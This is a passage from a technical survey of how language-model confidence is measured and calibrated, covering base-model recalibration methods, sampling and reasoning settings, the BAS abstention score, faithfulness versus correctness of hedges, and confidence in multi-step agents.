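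On MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chatbot version from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.097, but had only a few graded answers for each subject. DACA can also be used on open questions if the models judge whether a finished answer is correct, with "Yes" and "No" as the two options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052.

The base model doesn't have to be the chatbot's own. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence on medical questions using base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated base model gave the best result.

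### SupportCal and the questions that DACA discards

Dropping disagreements can waste a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots and their base models typically disagreed on 29% of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA and 47% of the mathematics problems in MathQA. Putting disagreements back into the fitting data improved calibration until about half were included, after which calibration got worse.

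SupportCal keeps all the questions but gives most disagreements less weight. The weight depends on how close the base model came to choosing the chatbot's answer:

support = P_base(chatbot's choice) / P_base(base model's own choice)

If the base model gives 40% to A and 30% to B, and the chatbot chooses B, the support is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The method computes the same ratio for one or more other base models and multiplies the support by the average of those ratios. If that average is 0.6, the question counts 0.45 times as much as one on which the chatbot and its base model agree. The other models help to show whether A and B are nearly tied or the base model is unsure about everything.

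These are average ECEs for 12 chatbots on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA. CAPE, another method that needs no graded answers, averages a chatbot's probabilities over different orderings of the options.

| Method | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's token probability | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| CAPE | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

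SupportCal consistently improved on DACA, but the gain was small compared with DACA's own. CAPE did slightly better than DACA on MathQA without using a base model, so some of the overconfidence there may have come from the order of the answer options.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found that when the chatbot and base model give different final answers, their predictions stay close through the early layers and then split sharply at one layer. To handle these disagreements, their method, Dual-Align, compares how steadily each model's predictions converge on its final answer after that layer, and chooses the temperature that brings the chatbot closer to the base model on this measure. It reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's chatbot version to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.108 without correction.

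DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align all produce one temperature, so none of them can fix a poor ranking.

### Is token probability the right signal?

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but a free-form answer spans several, and BaseCal's average of their probabilities doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose the answer is "Alexandre Dumas" and each word is one token. If the base model gives "Alexandre" 30% and then "Dumas" 98%, the average is 64%, although the probability of the whole name is only 29%. Easily predicted tokens like "Dumas" raise the average, which may be one reason BaseCal remains overconfident on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

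Multiplying the probabilities would instead give too low a score to answers that can be phrased in many ways, the problem that led Lin and colleagues to prefer stated confidence. Grouping sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, avoids both problems but takes dozens of responses per question. Their result also concerns the base model's confidence in its own most common answer, whereas BaseCal measures its confidence in an answer that another model wrote. The base model could be well calibrated on the first but not on the second.

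An older finding seems to favour stated confidence over probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on three sets of factual questions. Most of the chatbots didn't provide token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.078 by this measure and 0.024 when it stated a percentage. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often helped further, reducing GPT-4's ECE on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056.

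Stated confidence wasn't better in every case. Claude 1's was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities on the science questions. Llama 2's was better calibrated on all three question sets, but on two of them it was less useful than the sampled probabilities for choosing which answers to trust.

In newer results, whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities depends on the question format. On the four free-form datasets in *BaseCal*, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.31, against 0.41 for the chatbots' own token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions in *SupportCal*, stated confidence was clearly worse than token probabilities. Neither result undermines the case for using the base model, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the chatbots' own probabilities, which post-training had already affected. On *BaseCal*'s free-form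 datasets, BaseCal-ReEval had an average ECE of 0.19, better than both stated confidence and the chatbots' token probabilities.

### Separate from post-training, but not from pretraining

None of the methods that use a base model change the chatbot's answers, and a developer can add or remove these methods at any time. The BaseCal-Proj results suggest that post-training doesn't erase the base model's confidence. A single linear map recovered most of it from the chatbot's internal states, and a three-layer network did only slightly better.

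DACA uses the chatbot's own probabilities to determine which answers look doubtful, and uses the base model only to set the scale. This may be why another company's base model works nearly as well as one would hope the chatbot's own would. BaseCal takes both the scale and the ranking of answers from the base model, so its signal doesn't depend on how post-training changed the chatbot's confidence. But it depends heavily on pretraining. If both models learned the same false claim from the web, the base model will give it a high probability and BaseCal won't flag the error. If the chatbot learned a fact only in post-training, the base model may assign low confidence to a correct answer.

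The dependence also limits who can use these methods. BaseCal needs the base model's output layer, which companies with closed models rarely release. DACA can use an open base model instead, but it still needs the chatbot's probabilities for the answer options.

Without grading some answers, a developer can't tell whether the correction has worked. BaseCal-ReEval's average error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.26 on Natural Questions, although both are sets of similar-looking short factual questions. A developer couldn't have detected that difference from the confidence scores alone.

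## How sampling and reasoning settings affect confidence

A developer can also change a chatbot's confidence through its inference settings, without training or a second model. The main settings are the sampling temperature, the number of answers the software draws, and how much the model reasons before answering. A change that barely affects one kind of confidence signal can greatly alter another.

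### Temperature and agreement between samples

Take the question about the bridge again, and suppose for simplicity that each year is a single token. The model's probabilities for the three years then depend on the sampling temperature as follows:

| Sampling temperature | 1932 | 1934 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

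If confidence is measured as the share of samples that agree, confidence in the answer 1932 can range from 42% to 100% for the same model and question. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Repeated answers then agree, so every answer gets 100% whether it is right or wrong, and agreement no longer measures uncertainty. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that repeated runs at zero were perfectly consistent for every model it tested. It also found that higher temperatures lowered the average log-probability of the generated tokens, which changes any confidence score computed from those probabilities.

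A chatbot's answer and its confidence score can use different temperatures. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures and notes that the high-temperature ones can be used just to score the low-temperature ones. A chatbot could therefore show its answer at temperature zero and take the confidence score from other samples. This leaves the answer unchanged, but the score still depends on the temperatures the developer chooses.

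### Two temperature sweeps

Raising the temperature can reduce agreement among a model's sampled answers while barely changing its stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events, by drawing ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Agreement with the most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%, while the average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then fell to 33% at 2.0, where 8% of the outputs contained no readable answer. The model was overconfident at every temperature, and the ECE of its stated confidence stayed between 0.11 and 0.15.

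In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that temperature strongly affected the calibration of models that compare two responses and choose the better one. At temperatures from 0 to 1.5, the calibration error was lowest near 0.7 for most models and highest at zero.

The two results need not conflict, because the second sweep measured agreement between repeated verdicts rather than stated confidence. The error is high at a temperature of zero because every verdict gets 100% confidence, so the ECE equals the share of wrong verdicts. On one test set, where the judges were right 67% of the time on average, the ECE would be 0.33. Raising the temperature lowers agreement towards the judge's accuracy, and raising it too far can push agreement below that accuracy. The forecasting model's agreement also fell, from 29 points above its accuracy at a temperature of 0.2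 to slightly below it at 2.0.

However, a temperature of 0.7 does not give well-calibrated confidence for every model. With ten samples at that temperature, agreement between samples was overconfident for the Llama judges and underconfident for the Qwen ones. On a set of human preferences, the ECE of the agreement scores was 0.08 for Qwen 32B and 0.23 for Llama 70B. A developer would need graded answers to find the right temperature for each model, and could use the same grades to recalibrate the confidence scores directly.

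### The number of samples

Agreement also depends on how many answers the software draws. With two samples it can only be 50% or 100%, and small samples inflate it. If a judge is evenly split between two verdicts, the more common verdict will make up 69% of five samples on average, 62% of ten and 57% of thirty. Radharapu and colleagues tried between five and thirty samples and found the lowest calibration error at ten for most models. They report that confidence tended to become too high with more samples, although by this arithmetic it should fall.

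Sampling can also improve stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined the confidence stated in all the samples that gave the majority answer. In mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.713 with one sample to 0.814 with eight. The gains in other subjects were less than 0.05. Agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.705 in mathematics, no better than the confidence stated in a single answer. In a test with equal token budgets, agreement was much less informative after long reasoning than after short answers, possibly because reasoning leads the samples to the same answer even when it is wrong.

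### Confidence in the answer or in the system

When a system gives different answers to the same question, its confidence could describe either a particular answer or its overall chance of answering that question correctly. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use "response calibration" for matching confidence to the correctness of a particular answer. They propose "capability calibration", which matches confidence to the system's expected accuracy on the question, μ. This is the share of correct answers the system would give if sampled endlessly at the same settings.

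Suppose a system answers a question correctly in six of ten samples and states 60% confidence, but the answer it displays is one of the four wrong ones. If its true expected accuracy is 60%, the stated confidence is exactly right by the capability standard, and the squared error is (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0. By the single-answer standard, the target is zero because the displayed answer is wrong, so the stated confidence is 60 points too high and the squared error is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

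Averaged over all ten samples, the single-answer Brier score is 0.24, the same as System A's earlier score for giving 60% to ten answers, six of them right. Yet the confidence matches the system's ability perfectly. Yang and colleagues prove the general relationship:

average single-answer Brier score = capability Brier score + average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance of the grades, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the example. It comes from the randomness of sampling, so a confidence estimate based on the question alone can't remove it.

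The two standards conflict less than the example suggests. Over many questions like this one, a constant 60% would have an ECE of zero by the single-answer standard too, as System A's did. The choice of standard matters more for a signal that checks the displayed answer. If the signal detected the mistake and dropped to 10%, its squared error would fall from 0.36 to 0.01 by the single-answer standard but rise from 0 to 0.25 by the capability standard. The 10% is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust that answer.

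Capability is the better target before an answer exists, or when the system can try again. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ

which is 97% for four attempts at 60% each. A grade of zero for the displayed answer would wrongly suggest that further attempts were hopeless. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, predicting the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the grade of a single answer had a mean squared error of 0.154. A probe that read the model's internal states at the end of the question, trained to predict expected accuracy, had an error of 0.013.

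Stated confidence was a much less reliable guide to capability. When asked how likely it was to solve recent AIME problems, Qwen3-8B had a capability Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.28 expected from random numbers. Recalibration by isotonic regression reduced the score to 0.13. Gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.06 on the same problems without recalibration.

A developer can also train a model to meet both standards. In *CALIBER*, the model states its confidence once before reasoning and once after. Training compares the first number with the share of correct responses in a group, and the second with the grade of the particular answer.

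Confidence can be judged against whether a finished answer is right or against the model's expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that only expected accuracy is specific to a model. It also depends on the model's settings. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same answer to a question, so its expected accuracy on that question is either 0 or 1 and the two standards coincide.

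The researchers found that a model's average accuracy hardly changed across temperatures above zero. Gpt-oss-20b answered 65% of trivia questions correctly at a temperature of 1 and 66% at 0.25. Its accuracy on individual questions changed more, with a root-mean-square difference of about 14 percentage points. A capability score may therefore need to be rechecked when the temperature changes, even if overall accuracy is stable.

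Measuring capability also requires many answers to each question. Six right answers out of ten are compatible with an expected accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so Yang and colleagues graded 100 per question.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chatbots built on the same underlying models. They used six sets of questions, which made 36 comparisons, and the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of them. These are the results for three of the pairs on trivia questions, where reasoning has little effect on accuracy:

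| Ordinary chatbot → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

The models in each pair differ in training as well as in reasoning. Qwen3-32B should be a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. However, its published reasoning-mode figures are identical to those of another model, QwQ, in all 16 accuracy and calibration columns. One set is probably a copying error, which leaves six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

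A second experiment links the improvement more directly to the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at successive points and made them give an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models continued, but the ordinary chatbots showed no such trend. In one example, the model answered with the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence rose when it checked a supporting detail and fell when it considered Pericles instead. Removing this checking and backtracking from the reasoning made calibration worse, while asking the models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little.

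#### The evidence for over-reasoning

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the confidence label scientists had given each one, and asked models to restore it, with options from "low" to "very high". They then varied the number of tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning.

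With no reasoning, the model chose the right label 41.7% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. By the paper's measure, overconfidence, meaning labels that were too high, rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second task, involving expert classifications of cancer risks, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

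*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration. But the experiment measured how well the model estimated experts' confidence, not how well its own confidence matched how often it was right. A model could overestimate climate scientists' confidence and still be well calibrated about its own answers.

Web search helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than reasoning did, raising its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. However, the IPCC prints its confidence labels next to the statements, so the model may sometimes have looked up the label.

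Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose hypothesis lock-in as a mechanism for over-reasoning. The model settles on an answer early, later reasoning builds on it, and confidence grows even if the answer is wrong. Their evidence is weak. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on only 47 trick questions, and its calibration improved with more reasoning, with ECE falling from 0.104 on a light budget to 0.015 on a heavy one. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is incompatible with those ECE values because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

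*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* offers better evidence that early answers tend to persist through reasoning, but it didn't find that confidence grows. The researchers made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer immediately and compared those answers with its usual reasoned ones. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The model stated almost the same confidence with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

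Reasoning probably helps most when the model can check its answer. A forecasting model can't look up the outcome, and more reasoning won't supply evidence that is missing from the articles in its prompt. On questions of fact or mathematics, the model can test an answer against other things it knows. Yoon and colleagues graded the models' own answers, so their results are the stronger evidence for such questions, but they don't show that every increase in a reasoning budget will help.

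### Why temperature can't replace fine-tuning

Users sometimes want varied answers, such as a random city or a number drawn from a particular distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's outputs follow such a target distribution. This sense of "calibration" doesn't involve confidence in an answer.

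Researchers trained LoRA adapters for 12 chatbots on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions. On 12 other families, fine-tuning typically reduced the distance between the outputs and the target distribution by a factor of two to four. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature of the original chatbots, but no temperature gave both valid outputs and as good a fit as fine-tuning. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the original Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model they tested, beat both kinds of fine-tuning.

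Like temperature scaling, adjusting the sampling temperature can't change which token is most likely. If 4 is the most common number in the target distribution but the model gives 7 a higher probability, no temperature will make 4 more likely than 7. A higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that aren't numbers, so more outputs are invalid.

Fine-tuning can reverse the model's preferences, but it can also affect performance on other tasks. With the adapters on, many of the chatbots got worse at arithmetic, and gpt-oss-20b's overall score on a set of general tests fell from 0.46 to between 0.33 and 0.39. A developer can avoid these declines by switching the adapter on only for requests that call for random outputs.

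## Scoring confidence against the system's own right and wrong answers

An adapter, a new system prompt or a different temperature can change a chatbot's answers, its confidence or both. To find out whether the confidence is accurate, a developer therefore has to test the complete system people will use, on its own answers.

### Building the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the configuration: the weights and any adapters, the system prompt, the exact request for confidence, the sampling and reasoning settings, any tools, and any second model that supplies the score.
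2. Collect questions like those users will ask, and a separate set from subjects or formats that played no part in training or recalibration.
3. Run the system and save every answer with its confidence.
4. Grade these answers.
5. Set aside some of the graded answers for recalibration and calculate the final scores on the rest.
6. Report accuracy, calibration and discrimination for each subject, and separately for the unfamiliar questions.

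Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested 12 models in much this way. They asked each question once, at temperature zero, and requested both an answer and a confidence level. The questions came from MedQA (medical exams), AIME (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They graded the mathematics by exact match. For SimpleQA, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, and people who rechecked 200 of its grades agreed with all of them.

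The researchers used 1,000 SimpleQA answers for recalibration and another 1,000 for the final scores, but recalibration needed far fewer. For gpt-oss-120b, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 64% to 24% with ten graded answers, to 14% with 25, and to between 6% and 9% with 50 or more.

An average over subjects can hide large differences in calibration. The ECE of gpt-oss-120b was 3% on MedQA, 7% on AIME and 59% on SimpleQA. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that check text for false or unsupported statements. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%.

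Changing the mix of questions can also make a confidence threshold unreliable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. A standard method uses graded answers to set the threshold so that errors are very likely to stay below a chosen limit, in this case 10% of the answers given. When the researchers changed the mix of questions, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for different groups of questions kept two of the three models within the limit on school science questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

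Separate figures also need enough answers in each group. Even if a system makes no errors, a tester needs 29 graded answers to be 95% sure that its error rate is below 10%, because a system with a 10% error rate would get 29 in a row right about 5% of the time.

Some answers come without a usable confidence. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, confidence was missing or unusable in 1.8% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the wording of the request. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, could read a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 questions put to GPT-4.1 mini. Testers should report how many answers lack a usable confidence, because the remaining cases may be unusually easy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that testers should name the signal they tested, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated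 when its stated confidence is not.

### Why a score belongs to one configuration

Changing the format of the request can change a model's apparent confidence almost completely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero.

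The correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the 0.60 that the researchers had set as the minimum for a stable signal. They were low partly because the confidence numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. The formats also contradicted each other directly. Under those scoring rules, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

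Smaller changes to the prompt often have less effect. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on factual questions was about equally accurate across four prompt wordings and several numerical scales. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was more stable when the researchers reworded the question prompt (0.986 on their stability measure) than when they changed the request for confidence (0.913).

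Wu and colleagues made the models much less overconfident by asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then using the most probable one. Accuracy and the ranking of answers hardly changed. A developer who tested one version of the prompt and released the other would have the wrong figures for the released system.

Comparisons between methods may carry over to new settings better than the figures do. Yang and colleagues found that their ranking of confidence methods mostly stayed the same at different sampling temperatures. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, the same recalibration methods helped under every wording. After a change of prompt, however, Salem and colleagues had to recalibrate to restore their limit on errors.

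### BAS, a score for answering or abstaining

Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure whether a system's confidence helps someone decide when to accept an answer, which calibration and discrimination don't measure directly.

The scoring starts with a person who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). That penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 4 points at 80% and 19 points at 95%. With these penalties, accepting an answer scores at least as well on average as abstaining exactly when the answer's probability of being right is at least t.

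Different people have different thresholds, so BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A system that states confidence s gives its answer at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. Adding up the points gives

score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.90, and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer scores −3.62.

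If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s equals p. Honest confidence therefore gets the best expected score, as it does with the Brier score. In the opening example, System A, which gives 60% confidence to every answer, has a BAS of 0.23, while System B, which separates most of its right and wrong answers, has a BAS of 0.46.

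BAS differs from the Brier score in how it treats excessive doubt. Suppose a system gives one right answer and one wrong one. Its Brier score is about 0.50 whether it states 99.9% confidence in both answers or 0.1% in both. Its BAS is −2.45 in the first case and almost exactly zero in the second. A system that always doubts itself is useless, but it doesn't lead anyone to accept a false answer.

The penalty for a wrong answer has no limit, so Wu and colleagues treat any confidence above 99.99% as 99.99%. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty then scores −8.2. With a cap of 99%, it would score −3.6. Very negative results therefore depend partly on the cap and on how often a model claims to be certain. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama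 had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

#### Recalibration on SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues recalibrated five models on SimpleQA with isotonic regression. The last column of the table gives the result of the BAS formula when confidence is fixed at each model's accuracy in the main benchmark.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
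| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Recalibration nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error as measured by ECE, but the resulting confidence was still barely useful by BAS, though no longer harmful. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so confidence that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would give a BAS of 0.194. Its recalibrated confidence scored 0.024, about the same as stating 19.4% for every answer.

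Isotonic regression can't improve a poor ranking of answers by confidence, and Llama's ranking was poor from the start. Wu and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted answers as they accepted more of them, starting with the most confident, and averaged it over the whole range. The average was 75%, compared with about 81% if answers were accepted in random order. Recalibrated scores could show that most of Llama's answers were wrong, but not which ones.

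A model can also get a high BAS when its confidence is no more useful than a constant. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on MedQA, where it was right 91.3% of the time, but assigning 91.3% confidence to every answer would also have scored 0.70. Wu and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have a higher BAS, but the formula itself produces part of that trend. Comparing each model's score with the score for a constant confidence equal to its accuracy shows how much the model's own confidence adds.

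### The cost of abstaining

Yona and colleagues calculated how much weak discrimination hurts the performance of a system that abstains when unsure. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71.

Without abstaining, this system gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions. To reduce the wrong answers to 5, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. That leaves 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. With the paper's simulated scores, reducing this share to 5% would require withholding about 97% of the right answers.

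With an AUROC of 0.85, cutting wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions also removes about 28% of the right answers. This loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. These figures depend on the shape of the simulated scores, so a real system with the same AUROC could do better or worse. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROCs on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The Generalized Correctness Model reached 0.90 on trivia, so a trained outside predictor can reduce the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

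Newer models still have this problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and found that their stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The models usually stated lower confidence in their wrong answers, but it was often still high.

Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the share of questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly at every confidence threshold. A developer can always reduce errors by making the model abstain more often, but a better confidence signal should preserve more right answers at the same error rate. A single figure such as "95% accuracy on the questions answered" can't show this. They also recommend checking whether training a model to abstain makes it evasive on easy questions or less helpful in other tasks.

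### Should confidence match consistency or correctness?

A system can also hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. A strict limit on errors would require it to withhold all 100. Hedging gives readers all 100 with a warning, including the 60 right ones, and lets each reader decide how much risk to accept.

Yona and colleagues argue that developers should judge these hedges by faithfulness, the match between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. Their main reason is feasibility. A model may lack the information needed to separate its true claims from its false ones, but its consistency depends only on the model itself. If it would give an answer 60% of the time, it could in principle learn to detect this and hedge accordingly.

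They also argue that faithfulness gives each hedge a clear meaning. "I'm confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" means it might give a different one. Calibration doesn't require this, as System A's constant 60% showed.

Some researchers think that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues support this search but doubt that such a representation covers obscure facts, because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions. In response to the objection that users dislike hedging, they suggest local warnings, such as a flag on one date or one line of code.

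However, readers usually want to know whether an answer is true. The example of 100 hedged answers works only if answers the model gives 60% of the time are right about 60% of the time, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Ding analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 would therefore have sounded fairly sure of many wrong answers even if the confidence it expressed had been perfectly faithful to its consistency.

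GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions. It reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The participants had written their own prompts and not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. The larger model was again more consistent, with average agreement of 89% against 82%, although both were right 48% of the time. In a separate comparison, reasoning lowered the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's most consistent answers from 39% to 28%.

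Other studies suggest that the problem is common but varies by model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions and counted wrong answers that stayed the same in all eight further samples. These made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma 2 9B and 5% from Llama 3.1 8B. They accounted for nearly two-thirds of Qwen's errors, and a hedge that faithfully reflected the model's consistency would flag none of them. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores.

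*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. Four kinds of error detector performed poorly on them, but a probe that also used another model improved detection. This is a practical reason to use a second model, although Ding's exploratory tests with Claude found that GPT and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers.

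Faithfulness can also change when correctness doesn't. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model agreed with itself less and less as the sampling temperature rose, while its stated confidence and, over most of the range, its accuracy hardly changed. Judged by faithfulness, the model went from underconfident to overconfident. Gani and colleagues found that their results depended on how they measured confidence, and they suggest that a model may not have a single underlying level of uncertainty for its words to match.

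*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how well the confidence expressed in an answer matches whether that answer was right. This is close to the standard that Yona and colleagues want to replace, so the term can cause confusion.

Faithfulness is a reasonable test of whether the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it answers the same question, and a developer can use it where no graded answers exist. It can't replace testing correctness when people will act on the answers. A developer can measure how far the two standards diverge by grading the answers the model gives most consistently. Faithful hedges will be a good guide to the truth if nearly all of those answers are right, but not if half are wrong, as with GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

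### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching for a page or opening a file, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Its confidence can refer to the next step or to the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task.

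Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time. An agent that states 50% for each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But if both steps depend on the same guess, they succeed or fail together, and the task succeeds 50% of the time. If success in one step rules out success in the other, the task never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them,

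P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The researchers measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting all of them right, but the actual rate was 62%.

They therefore propose asking the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the task, and comparing each reply with the final outcome. Only the task needs a grade, not the individual steps. Their summary measure, TC-ECE, is the ordinary ECE calculated over all these replies together.

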